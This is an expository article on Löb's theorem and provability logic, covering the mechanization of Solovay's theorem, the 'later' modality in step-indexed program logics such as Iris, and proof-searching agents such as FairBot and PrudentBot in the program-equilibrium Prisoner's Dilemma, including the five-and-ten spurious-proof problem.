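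The logic D, for which Craig interpolation fails, lies strictly between GL and S. It extends GL with the axioms ¬□⊥ and □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B). These axioms are true under every realization if T proves no false Σ1 sentences, because a disjunction of provability claims is itself Σ1.

When U contains every true sentence, there are only four possibilities, and each depends on how reliable T is:

| Theory T | Logic of the true laws about provability in T |
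|---|---|
| Proves only true sentences | S |
| Proves a false sentence, but no false Σ1 sentence | D |
| Proves a false Σ1 sentence and has infinite height | GL with every Fₙ |
| Has height n | GL with ¬Fₙ |

The logic of what T proves about its own provability depends only on the height of T, so it is the same for the first three rows. The rows differ in which principles about T's provability are true.

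### What Lean does not yet prove

Two related results still contained a `sorry` in the release that Saitou and Noguchi describe, although the classification theorem depends on neither.

In the version of Solovay's theorem above, each formula that GL cannot prove has its own realization. The uniform version states that a single realization f works for all of them: for every formula A, GL proves A exactly when T proves f(A). The sentences f(p), f(q) and so on would then satisfy no laws about provability beyond those of GL.

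The other is that D is a provability logic. A pen-and-paper proof shows that if T proves no false Σ1 sentences, D is the provability logic of T relative to T plus the sentences □σ → σ for all Σ1 sentences σ. The Lean proof is missing a fact about how strong these added sentences are. This fact implies that no consistent extension of T by a computably listable set of Π1 sentences proves all of them. The proof of this fact uses partial truth definitions, formulas that define truth for sentences of limited complexity, which the library does not have yet.

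### Proofs by other routes

*Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points* (Pakhomov, 2017) reports that Sambin, in a mailing-list discussion, suggested Solovay's theorem as an important theorem with essentially only one proof. The paper then gives a proof that constructs the sentences differently.

Pakhomov defines them explicitly, without the diagonal lemma. His example is the formula ◇v → (◇u → ◇(v ∧ u)), whose countermodel has a fork with v true on one side and u on the other. Both sentences use the towers of powers 1, 2, 2² = 4, 2⁴ = 16, 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and so on. The sentence for v states that PA is inconsistent and that the number of towers no larger than the code of the first proof of 0 = 1 is even. The sentence for u states the same with "odd" in place of "even". PA refutes their conjunction but neither sentence alone.

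The argument still relies on Gödel's second theorem and on results of Pavel Pudlák whose proofs use the diagonal lemma. It also depends on coding details that other proofs can leave open, such as how long a number's name is, and this would complicate mechanizing it.

Henk, in *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL*, keeps Solovay's sentences but gives the points of the model a more concrete meaning as models of PA, most of whose elements may lie beyond the ordinary numbers. An arrow leads from one model to another if the first can define the second inside itself, together with a truth predicate for it. A sentence is provable according to a model exactly when it is true in every model that its arrows lead to. Without the truth predicate requirement, each point would have an arrow to itself, because every model can define itself, and □φ → φ would be true everywhere. Henk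 shows that every finite GL-model has a counterpart in this structure that makes the same formulas true. Since this uses the main ingredients of Solovay's proof, Henk calls it a new perspective rather than a new proof.

In November 2026, Becker and Sierra Miranda replaced the countermodel with a failed proof search. They treat proof search in the sequent calculus as a game between a verifier and a refuter, where a proof is a winning strategy for the verifier. The game always ends, so if there is no proof, the refuter has a winning strategy. This strategy forms a finite tree, which they embed in arithmetic with sentences like Solovay's. For □p → p, the search gets stuck almost at once, with □p on the left and p on the right, and the tree is the two-point model used above.

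This makes little difference for GL, but it helps with a logic called ER, which has one box for each of two theories. The second theory proves that the first is sound, as PA does for IΣ1, so □₁(□₀A → A) is an axiom. Models made of points and arrows do not suit this logic. The new axiom requires every point at the end of a □₁-arrow to have a □₀-arrow to itself, and Löb's axiom for □₀ rules out such arrows. The models could then have no □₁-arrows, so □₁⊥ would be a law. Becker and Sierra Miranda avoid the conflict because their trees need to satisfy only the axiom instances relevant to the formula in question. Their proof for ER is almost the same as the one for GL.

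None of these three arguments seems to have been mechanized. Saitou and Noguchi knew of no other work on the arithmetical side in September 2026, and Becker and Sierra Miranda do not mention a mechanization of their proof. That proof may be the easiest of the three to add to the Lean library, which already has a sequent calculus for GL and the simultaneous diagonal lemma.

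## Is the Löb rule used in program verification the same theorem?

No, although the two have the same form. Logics for reasoning about programs have an operator ▷, pronounced "later", and a rule that derives P from a proof of ▷P → P. But ▷ counts steps of computation, and every proposition P implies ▷P. In PA, P does not generally imply that P is provable, so the many machine-checked proofs that use ▷ do not directly establish anything about what PA can prove.

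### Circular definitions

Programs often use data types that refer to themselves. *A modal typing system for self-referential programs and specifications* (Nakano, 2017) describes objects that represent natural numbers, each with its own method for adding another such object. To add x and y, a program can use x's method on y or y's method on x, and both choices meet the same circular specification. But a successor operation defined with the first choice works, while one defined with the second can make the program alternate between two objects forever.

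Unrestricted circularity also leads to contradiction if we read types as propositions and programs as their proofs, so that a function from S to T proves that S implies T. Suppose the type S is the same as S → T. Any S is then a function that takes an S, so we can apply it to itself and get a T. This self-application is a function from S to T, so it is also an S, and applying it to itself gives a T. Since T was arbitrary, every proposition has a "proof", which is a program that never finishes.

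The same trouble arises in defining which values belong to a type. *Logical Step-Indexed Logical Relations* (Dreyer 2009) points out that the obvious definition for a recursive type is not well-founded, because checking a value requires unfolding the type, and the unfolded type contains the original one. Memory cells that can hold functions add another circularity, because whether a value has a given type depends on the types of the cells in memory, and those types depend on memory in turn.

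Step-indexing breaks these circles by defining "v behaves like a τ for n more steps of computation" instead of "v has type τ". Unfolding a value or reading a cell takes a step, so the definition for n only has to refer to smaller numbers. *Later Credits* (Spies, Gäher et al., 2022) traces the method to Appel and McAllester's 2001 work on programs that come with proofs of their own safety.

### The rule and its proof

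In a step-indexed logic, a proposition holds or fails at each number n of remaining steps. If it holds at n, it must also hold at every smaller number. The proposition ▷P holds at n when P holds at every number smaller than n. The count falls as a program runs, so smaller numbers come later in time. No number is smaller than 0, so ▷P always holds at 0.

An implication P → Q holds at n if Q holds at every k ≤ n where P does. If only n itself were considered, an implication could hold at n and fail at a smaller number.

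**Löb rule.** If ▷P → P holds at every n, then P holds at every n.

At 0, ▷P is true, so P is true. If P is true at 0, 1, …, n − 1, then ▷P is true at n, so P is true at n. By induction, P is true everywhere.

This resembles the earlier argument that Löb's axiom holds in finite GL-models. The numbers up to some limit form such a model if we draw an arrow from each number to every smaller one, and □ in that model is defined the same way as ▷. But unlike a variable in a GL-model, which can be true at any set of points, a proposition here must stay true as the count falls, so the law P → ▷P holds.

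It also gives a stronger form of the rule, the single implication (▷P → P) → P. The inductive proof of P at n uses ▷P → P only at numbers up to n, and an implication that holds at n also holds at every smaller number.

### Recursion as a type

Read as a type, the rule describes an operation that programmers know well:

fix : (▶A → A) → A

Here ▶A is the type of data that will be an A after one more step. fix takes a function from ▶A to A and returns an A.

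*First steps in synthetic guarded domain theory* (Birkedal, Møgelberg et al., 2012) interprets a type as a sequence of sets, where the nth set contains what a program can see of the data in n steps. For infinite streams of numbers, that set contains the possible first n entries. A stream consists of a number now and another stream one step later, so its type satisfies Str ≅ N × ▶Str.

Suppose we want the stream 0, 1, 2, …, and define it as 0 followed by the same stream with 1 added to each entry. The function we give to fix takes a stream s that will be available later, adds 1 to its entries, and puts 0 in front. The successive approximations are:

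- with one step, (0);
- with two steps, 0 followed by (0) with 1 added, which is (0, 1);
- with three steps, 0 followed by (0, 1) with 1 added, which is (0, 1, 2).

Each approximation determines the next, so there is exactly one solution. The useless definition "let s be s" does not pass the type checker, because it would need a function that turns any ▶Str into a Str immediately.

Nakano gives Curry's combinator Y, a standard device for recursion, the type (•X → X) → X, where • is another symbol for "later". This relies on a circular type, S = •S → T, which is the equation for ψ in the first line of the proof of Löb's theorem with "later" in place of "provable". The rest of that proof carries over, with P → ▷P replacing both D1 and D3. Unlike D1, P → ▷P can be used on an assumption, so the program version ends in an implication and Löb's theorem does not.

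*Classifying topoi in synthetic guarded domain theory* (2022) shows that Löb induction and recursion are equivalent for a broad class of later operators. To get recursion from induction, one uses the Löb rule to prove that a function from ▶A to A has exactly one fixed point, then takes that fixed point.

### Proving that a loop is safe

Birkedal and colleagues also use ▷ to define what it means for a program to run without errors. Let t be a program, s the contents of memory, and Q a condition on the final result. Then eval(t, s, Q) holds if one of the following does:

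- t has finished, and its result satisfies Q;
- t with memory s can take a step to some t′ with memory s′, and ▷eval(t′, s′, Q) holds.

A program stuck in an error state has not finished and cannot take a step, so eval fails for it.

If a program t steps to itself without changing memory, then ▷eval(t, s, Q) implies eval(t, s, Q) by the second clause, with t′ = t and s′ = s. By the Löb rule, eval(t, s, Q) therefore holds.

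This works for every Q, even one that no result satisfies. That is correct, because eval guarantees only that the program never hits an error and that *if* it finishes, the result satisfies Q.

### From Nakano to Iris

Nakano introduced the operator in *A Modality for Recursion* (2000) to allow self-reference without Russell's paradox. Appel, Melliès and colleagues named it "later" in *A Very Modal Model of a Modern, Major, General Type System* (2007) and applied it to machine code, which consists of labelled blocks that jump to one another. To prove the whole program safe, they assume that every label has its intended type later, check each block under that assumption, and apply the Löb rule. They proved in Coq that their type system is sound for a simple machine.

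Their logic is closer to GL than its successors are. A type can be any set of pairs of a value and a world state, including one that a change in memory makes false. So τ implies ▷τ only for types they call "necessary", and they describe the system as Gödel–Löb logic. They also evaluate implication separately in each world, as GL does, so an implication between two necessary types may not be necessary. For example, if the worlds were the natural numbers, ▷⊥ → ⊥ would be false at 0 and true everywhere else.

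Birkedal and colleagues moved to the topos of trees, where every proposition satisfies P → ▷P and both types and propositions can vary with the number of steps. They used it to model a language with recursive types and memory cells that can hold functions. The definitions look almost like ordinary set theory, with ▷ appearing explicitly in two places in the interpretation of types.

The most widely used descendant is Iris, a framework in Rocq for proving properties of concurrent programs. It is a separation logic, meaning that its assertions describe which parts of memory a piece of code may use. The Iris Project lists 21 papers from 2026 conferences, including work on a scheduler for OCaml 5, WebAssembly, and a verification tool for Rust. Version 4.5 came out in March 2026 (Rocq package page, 2026). According to the Iris Project's *Iris 4.5 and std++ 1.13 release*, it adds a general interface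 for step-indexed logics and extends the tactics for later credits. A proof can collect these credits as the program runs and spend them to remove a ▷.

*Building Blocks for Step-Indexed Program Logics* (Somers, Hinrichsen et al., 2026) packages the treatment of program steps into one reusable operator and adds it to four existing projects. *Completeness of Iris-Based Program Logics* (Hostert, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the first proofs that logics built on Iris are complete; earlier work had shown only that they are sound. Both teams mechanized their results in Rocq.

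Some proof assistants build ▷ into the language instead. *Logical Relations on Display* (2026) proves one theorem twice, first by constructing the topos of trees explicitly and then in Guarded Cubical Agda, where ▷ is primitive. The explicit construction needs no extension of the underlying theory, but the Guarded Cubical Agda proof relies on two flags marked as unsafe, so accepting it means trusting more than the ordinary kernel.

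### Why steps can be infinite numbers

The safety proof for the loop works whether or not the program halts. Proving that a program halts requires more, and counting with natural numbers makes this harder. *Transfinite Iris* (Spies, Gäher and colleagues, 2021) traces the difficulty to the existential property, which requires that if the logic proves "there is an x such that P(x)", then P(x) is valid for some particular x.

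The formula ▷ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n copies of ▷ in front, is true at k exactly when k is less than n. So "there is an n such that ▷ⁿ⊥" is true at every k, since we can choose n = k + 1. This claim is therefore valid in the logic even though no single n makes ▷ⁿ⊥ true at every k. In the same way, a claim that a program finishes within some number of steps can be valid even when no fixed number works, because the number may depend on how many steps we observe.

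Spies and colleagues replaced the natural numbers with ordinals, which continue past all the finite numbers with ω, ω + 1 and so on. Ordinals have no infinite descending sequences, so the Löb rule still holds by induction. At ω every ▷ⁿ⊥ is false, and so is the existence claim.

The general argument is similar. Suppose that for each x, P(x) fails at some ordinal, and choose an ordinal above all of these. P(x) fails there too for every x, because a proposition that holds at an ordinal also holds at every smaller one. So "there is an x such that P(x)" fails at the chosen ordinal and is not valid. With natural numbers instead of ordinals, this argument does not work when there are infinitely many x, because the numbers where P(x) fails may have no upper bound.

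Spies and colleagues used the new version to prove in Coq that programs terminate, and that one program terminates whenever another does. However, the new version loses the rule that "later, there is an n such that P(n)" implies "there is an n such that later P(n)", which holds with natural numbers. The rule fails at ω when P(n) is ▷ⁿ⊥. The first statement is then true, because it concerns only finite steps, but the second is false.

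Transfinite Iris began as a separate version of Iris. In July 2025, Iris 4.4 added transfinite step-indexing to the main version's resource algebras, the structures that describe ownership (Iris Project, *Release of Iris 4.4 and std++ 1.12, Announcement of iris-contrib*). The Lean port of Iris had not yet adopted the change when Song, de Medeiros and Carneiro (2025) discussed the port that winter.

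### The exact difference from provability

The table compares provability in PA with ▷ over natural-number steps. The symbol □ means provability in the second column and ▷ in the third.

| Law | Provability in PA | Later |
|---|---|---|
| □(□A → A) → □A | Yes | Yes |
| A → □A | For Σ1 sentences, but not in general | Yes |
| (□A → A) → A | Not in general | Yes |
| □(A ∨ B) → (□A ∨ □B) | Not in general | Yes |
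| A ∨ ¬A | Yes | Not in general |
| ¬□⊥ | True, but PA cannot prove it | False at every step |

The third law is the strong Löb axiom. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* shows with a short derivation that it is equivalent to the first two together. Assume the strong axiom and A, and let B be A ∧ □A. Since □B implies □A, we have □B → B. The strong axiom then gives B, which includes □A, so A → □A. Putting a box in front of the strong axiom and distributing it with axiom K gives Löb's axiom.

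For the converse, assume □A → A. The second law gives □(□A → A), so Löb's axiom gives □A, and the assumption then gives A.

Adding the strong axiom to GL would make the box useless. With ⊥ for A, the axiom becomes ¬¬□⊥. Classical logic cancels the two negations, leaving □⊥, and □A then follows for every A. Intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law A ∨ ¬A, does not allow this inference. For ▷, ¬¬▷⊥ is true at every step, while ▷⊥ is true only at step 0.

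Intuitionistic strong Löb logic, or iSL, consists of intuitionistic logic, necessitation, axiom K and the strong Löb axiom. The model that counts with natural numbers also validates some laws that iSL does not prove. For example, (P → Q) ∨ (Q → P) holds in the model because one of any two propositions holds at every number where the other does. *Sequent Calculus in the Topos of Trees* (2015) identifies the exact propositional logic of this model, a system stronger than iSL called KM_lin.

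The law A → □A can hold when □ is read as provability. HA*, an extension of Heyting arithmetic, proves the law about its own proofs. Visser and Litak doubt that HA* is convincing as a philosophical theory, but find it useful as a technical tool. The provability logic of HA* contains iSL and some further laws. Visser and Zoethout found another extension of Heyting arithmetic for which iSL is exactly the right provability logic. Their construction uses "slow provability", which allows only axioms whose codes are small in a technical sense. Every number is small in this sense, but Heyting arithmetic cannot prove this.

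### Rocq proofs about strong Löb logic

iSL has machine-checked results of its own. Shillito, van der Giessen and colleagues (2023), in *A new calculus for intuitionistic Strong Löb logic*, verified a sequent calculus for it in Coq, along with a procedure for removing cuts. Its box rule shows how the logic differs from GL:

- In GL, from Γ, □Γ, □A ⇒ A, infer Φ, □Γ ⇒ □A.
- In iSL, from Φ, Γ, □A ⇒ A, infer Φ, □Γ ⇒ □A.

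Φ contains the assumptions without a box in front. The GL rule drops them from the premise, because a true statement may not be provable. The iSL rule keeps them, because whatever is true now is also true later, and it can drop □Γ because Γ already implies it. To prove p → □p in iSL, we need only the premise p, □p ⇒ p, which holds trivially. The GL rule would leave □p ⇒ p, which GL does not prove.

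Shillito and colleagues also proved that backward search in this calculus terminates whatever the order of the rules. Search in an earlier calculus for iSL terminated only under a suitable strategy. The Rocq program for uniform interpolants discussed earlier also covers iSL.

### Using ▷ for agents that search for proofs

The Löb rule for ▷ needs neither codes for sentences nor D3, so proving it in Iris cannot replace the work Saitou and Noguchi did for PA.

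Putting ▷ into the definition of a modal agent would also change the agent. Two FairBots, each of which cooperates if it proves that the other does, would still cooperate with each other. But iSL refutes every statement of the form ¬□A. Since □⊥ implies □A, the statement ¬□A would imply ¬□⊥, which contradicts ¬¬□⊥. So if an agent's choice depends on its opponent's cooperation *not* being provable, that condition would never be met.

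Fixed points also differ between iSL and GL. If p occurs only inside boxes in A(p), then the solution of p ↔ A(p) in iSL is A(⊤), which is A(p) with p replaced by "true". For example, the solution of p ↔ ¬□p in iSL is ¬□⊤, which is equivalent to ⊥, while in GL it is ¬□⊥.

FairBot's game against an agent that always defects depends on this difference. FairBot cooperates with that agent if and only if □⊥ holds, so to conclude that FairBot defects, we assume PA is consistent. The corresponding assumption for ▷ is ¬▷⊥, and adding it to iSL would make the logic inconsistent.

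## Why does Löb's theorem make proof-searching agents cooperate?

Proof-searching agents of the right kind cooperate because a proof that they cooperate is enough to make them do so. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other does. PA proves that if it proves they both cooperate, then they do. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that they both cooperate. The same reasoning can also lead a proof-searching agent to make a bad choice.

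### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the one-shot version, they play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

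*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version of the game where the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore the code and always make the same move. CliqueBot, which goes back to the 1980s, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. It is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But two CliqueBots that differ in a trivial detail will defect against each other.

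A more flexible program might simulate its opponent and copy its move. When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, so neither ever chooses. The program can stop this regress by cooperating outright with some small probability ε and simulating its opponent otherwise, because the chain of simulations then eventually ends. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program, called ε-grounded FairBot, is in equilibrium with the proof-based FairBot described next, meaning that the two cooperate and neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

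Searching for proofs avoids the regress in another way, since it is often possible to prove what a program does without running it.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues represent an agent as a formula of arithmetic with one free variable. X(Y) is the sentence we get by putting the code of agent Y into the formula X. X cooperates with Y if X(Y) is true and defects if it is false. The diagonal lemma lets an agent's formula refer to its own code. These agents can search through all proofs, however long, which no real program can do.

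FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).

Now let two FairBots play each other. They may be written differently, so let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". Every entry in the middle column is a theorem of PA:

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
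| 1 | □B → A and □A → B | Definition of FairBot |
| 2 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | D1 and D2 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem on line 3 |

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. It is surprising because mutual defection seems just as consistent, with each FairBot defecting because it has no proof that the other cooperates. They cooperate instead because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. If both agents cooperated by default and defected only if they found a proof that the other defects, the same four-line argument would show that they both defect.

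The proof uses nothing about the agents' code beyond line 1, so the FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different theories. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is consistent". The argument works because both theories contain PA.

### PrudentBot and modal agents

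FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which would have cooperated anyway, and so gets 2 points where it could have had 3. PrudentBot corrects this by also checking how its opponent treats DefectBot. It cooperates with X when both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. PA+2 also has the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, which is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, and so on. Since PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from ¬□⊥, we can write PrudentBot's definition with one kind of box:

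PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

Both agents belong to a larger class. A modal agent X has a modal formula φ and a list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Every variable in φ must be inside a box, so X's move depends only on what is provable about Z. Each modal agent has a rank, and the Yᵢ must have lower rank than X, which rules out circular definitions. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot use no Yᵢ and have rank 0, while PrudentBot uses DefectBot and has rank 1.

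When two modal agents X and Y meet, substituting Y's definition into X's gives an equation for X(Y) in which X(Y) occurs only inside boxes. By the fixed-point theorem of GL, this equation has a solution built only from ⊥, connectives and boxes, and all its solutions are equivalent. PA therefore proves that X(Y) is equivalent to this solution.

### Working out who cooperates

In a finite GL-model, the truth of a formula without variables at a point depends only on the point's height, which is the number of arrows in the longest path from it. This is because a point of height n has arrows to points of every smaller height and to no others. For these formulas, we can therefore replace all finite GL-models with one chain of points 0, 1, 2, …, in which every number has an arrow to each smaller number.

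We evaluate a match by working upwards from 0. Every boxed formula is true at 0, which determines each agent's move there. At each later point, □A is true if A was true at every smaller point. Each boxed formula can change only once, from true to false, because once A is false at some point, □A is false at every later point. If no boxed formula changes between one point and the next, none will change later, so we can stop.

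One commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) thinks of the points as successive days of a discussion. On this reading, FairBot cooperates today if its opponent has cooperated on every previous day.

PA proves a formula without variables exactly when the formula is true at every point of the chain, and PA+k proves it exactly when it is true from point k onwards. The value the formula settles on is its truth value in the ordinary natural numbers, which gives the agent's actual move. This assumes that PA proves only true sentences, so ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on are all false.

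For example, let PrudentBot play CooperateBot. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PrudentBot's first condition holds at every point. The second condition is □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), since CooperateBot does not defect against DefectBot. The formula in brackets is equivalent to □⊥, which is true only at point 0, so the second condition is true at points 0 and 1 and false from 2 onwards. PrudentBot therefore defects, and PA+2 proves it.

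Here are the moves of FairBot and PrudentBot at the first few points, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Move | Reduces to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against CooperateBot | □⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against FairBot | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D | D |
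| PrudentBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |

The settled values give the results of all the matches. Each cell has the row agent's move first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
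| **FairBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

With the payoffs above, if each of these four agents plays all four once, including a copy of itself, PrudentBot gets 8 points, FairBot 7, DefectBot 6 and CooperateBot 4.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues), a workshop version of the work, describes a Haskell program that calculates such results efficiently. The program does not produce a proof for a kernel to check.

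### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself only if it can prove that the copy defects against DefectBot. The table shows that PrudentBot's cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥, so proving that the copy defects amounts to proving ¬□⊥. PA cannot prove ¬□⊥, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but PA+1 has it as an axiom.

If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, the second condition in this match would be □¬□⊥, which is true at point 0 and false at every later point. Two such agents would defect against each other. They would defect against FairBot too, because FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot is also equivalent to □⊥.

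A stronger theory in the second condition lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot* (2026) describes an agent that cooperates with X when □□X(itself) holds, meaning PA proves that PA proves X cooperates with it. This agent cooperates with itself and is unexploitable. But its cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □□⊥, which PA+1 cannot refute without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore defects against this agent, but would cooperate if the second condition used PA+2. Barasz and colleagues point out that such a change is just as safe, since PrudentBot still requires a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

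### What GL proves and what it leaves out

Each case of mutual cooperation between FairBot and PrudentBot follows from a single theorem of GL. For two FairBots, the theorem is that if A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A hold, and provably hold, then A ∧ B, which a GL prover can check. It follows that PA proves both agents cooperate, so the proofs they are looking for exist and they do cooperate. This conclusion does not require assuming that PA is consistent.

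Defection does need such assumptions. FairBot's defection against DefectBot requires ¬□⊥, and PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot requires ¬□□⊥. Both assumptions are true in the standard natural numbers, but neither GL nor PA proves either one.

The claim that FairBot is unexploitable also depends on the soundness of PA, and it applies to every opponent, modal or not. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and X does cooperate because PA proves only true sentences. The last step is an instance of □q → q, which is an axiom of Solovay's logic S but not a theorem of GL. PA cannot prove the claim even for DefectBot, where it becomes □⊥ → ⊥, the consistency of PA.

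Other results cover all modal agents. Barasz and colleagues prove, for instance, that modal agents respond only to behaviour. If PA proves that Y and Z make the same move against every agent, then any modal agent makes the same move against Y as against Z. CliqueBot does not have this property, so it is not a modal agent. A GL prover can check any particular match, but the general statement needs a proof about the definition of modal agents.

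Another such result is that an agent of rank 0 can't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and still take advantage of CooperateBot, which is why PrudentBot has to refer to DefectBot. Suppose X has rank 0 and achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, so PA proves X(FairBot), and therefore also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. X's formula φ has only one input, its opponent's move against X. PA proves that this input is true for both FairBot and CooperateBot, so X cooperates with both.

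### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation with less machinery. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, one of the examples has two agents whose moves A and B satisfy

□(□A → B) → A and □A → B.

Let A be the statement that the first agent cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. The second agent cooperates if it can prove A. The first cooperates if it can prove □A → B, which means that the second agent cooperates if the first provably does. The second agent's definition makes □A → B a theorem. By D1, □(□A → B) is a theorem too, so A follows from the first agent's definition. Applying D1 to A gives □A, and B follows.

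**Payor's lemma.** If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and K on line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Hypothesis |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation on line 4 |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 |

The proof of Löb's theorem needs D3 and a specially constructed sentence ψ. The proof of Payor's lemma needs neither, so the lemma holds in K and every stronger modal logic with necessitation. However, its hypothesis (line 3) is stronger than the hypothesis of Löb's theorem (line 4), which the proof derives from line 3.

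In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Andrew Critch used the lemma to prove cooperation in groups. Let E be the sentence "everyone cooperates", and let □E mean that every member's theory proves E. Each member cooperates if its own theory proves □E → E. If every member's theory proves this, everyone cooperates, so □(□E → E) → E holds and the lemma gives E. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this approach, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

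With only two players, the corresponding agent cooperates when □(□A → B) holds, where A is its own move and B its opponent's. *Is there only one FairBot* shows that this is FairBot under another description. FairBot's condition is A ↔ □B, so we substitute □B for A in the new condition and check that GL proves

□B ↔ □(□□B → B).

The left-to-right direction is immediate. For the other direction, □B implies □□B, so □(□□B → B) implies □(□B → B), and Löb's axiom gives □B. The two conditions therefore have the same solution. Payor's approach gives a simpler proof that FairBots cooperate, but the proof that these agents *are* FairBots still uses Löb's axiom. Payor also noticed that one of the constructions turns into a proof of Löb's theorem, and was unsure how different the two methods are.

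The lemma may be more useful when agents have probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose □x means "x has probability at least 0.9". Axiom K fails, because x → y and x can each have probability 0.9 while y has only 0.8. But line 2 of Payor's proof applies K only to a theorem, and if x → y is certain, y is at least as probable as x. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) uses this weaker principle to prove a probabilistic version of the lemma. Löb's theorem fails in theories of this kind, according to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023).

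### The five-dollar mistake

Löb's theorem can also make an agent choose badly. Suppose an agent can take either 5 dollars or 10. It knows its own source code and tries to prove what it would get from each choice. Let A be the amount it takes, U the amount it receives, and S the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

Suppose the agent takes the 5 dollars if it finds a proof of S, and otherwise takes the 10. If S is provable, the agent takes the 5 dollars and receives 5. The first half of S is then true, and the second half is true because its antecedent, A = 10, is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S, and the agent takes the 5 dollars.

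The sentence PA proved, A = 10 → U = 0, is true because the agent does not take the 10 dollars, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true. The mistake is to treat this sentence as information about what would happen if the agent took the 10 dollars. Proofs like this are called spurious.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that this agent is designed to fail, since its code singles out one strange sentence. An agent that searches through all proofs and acts on the first useful one might find an ordinary proof that 10 dollars is better before a proof of S. Then "if S is provable, the agent takes 5" need not hold, and the argument fails.

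The objection is correct about the simple argument, but *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) gives a less artificial case. The agent accepts any valid proof that some action is best, and gets its proofs from a separate program that searches only for proofs that the 5-dollar action is best. The program finds one by the same use of Löb's theorem, and the agent checks the proof, finds it valid and takes 5 dollars. So a proof searcher can lead an agent to take a bad action without ever making a logical mistake.

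The same thing might happen by accident. Suppose the environment does a long calculation before it pays out the 10 dollars. An ordinary proof that 10 is better has to include the calculation, while the spurious proof can leave it out. A search that favours short proofs might find the spurious one first. cousin_it did not know whether an environment could be designed to make this happen to an agent that checks all proofs in order of length.

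### Proposed repairs

One suggestion is to have the agent act at random with a small probability, so that neither A = 5 nor A = 10 is certain to be false. cousin_it replies that this causes trouble when the world contains several copies of the agent, such as a simulation used to predict its choice. If the copies randomize independently, the agent can't learn from the random choices how the copies' decisions are connected. If they share one source of randomness, whoever describes the problem has to tell the agent where its copies are.

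Spurious reasoning can also arise without Löb's theorem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an example in agents that use betting markets to estimate what their actions lead to. A trader bets that an action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action, so the bet is never settled and the trader loses nothing.

Another fix hides the agent's source code from its prover. PA then cannot prove that a proof of S would make the agent take 5 dollars, so the argument fails at its first step. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* objects that this separates the decision process from the rest of the world, when the point was to study agents that are part of the world they reason about.

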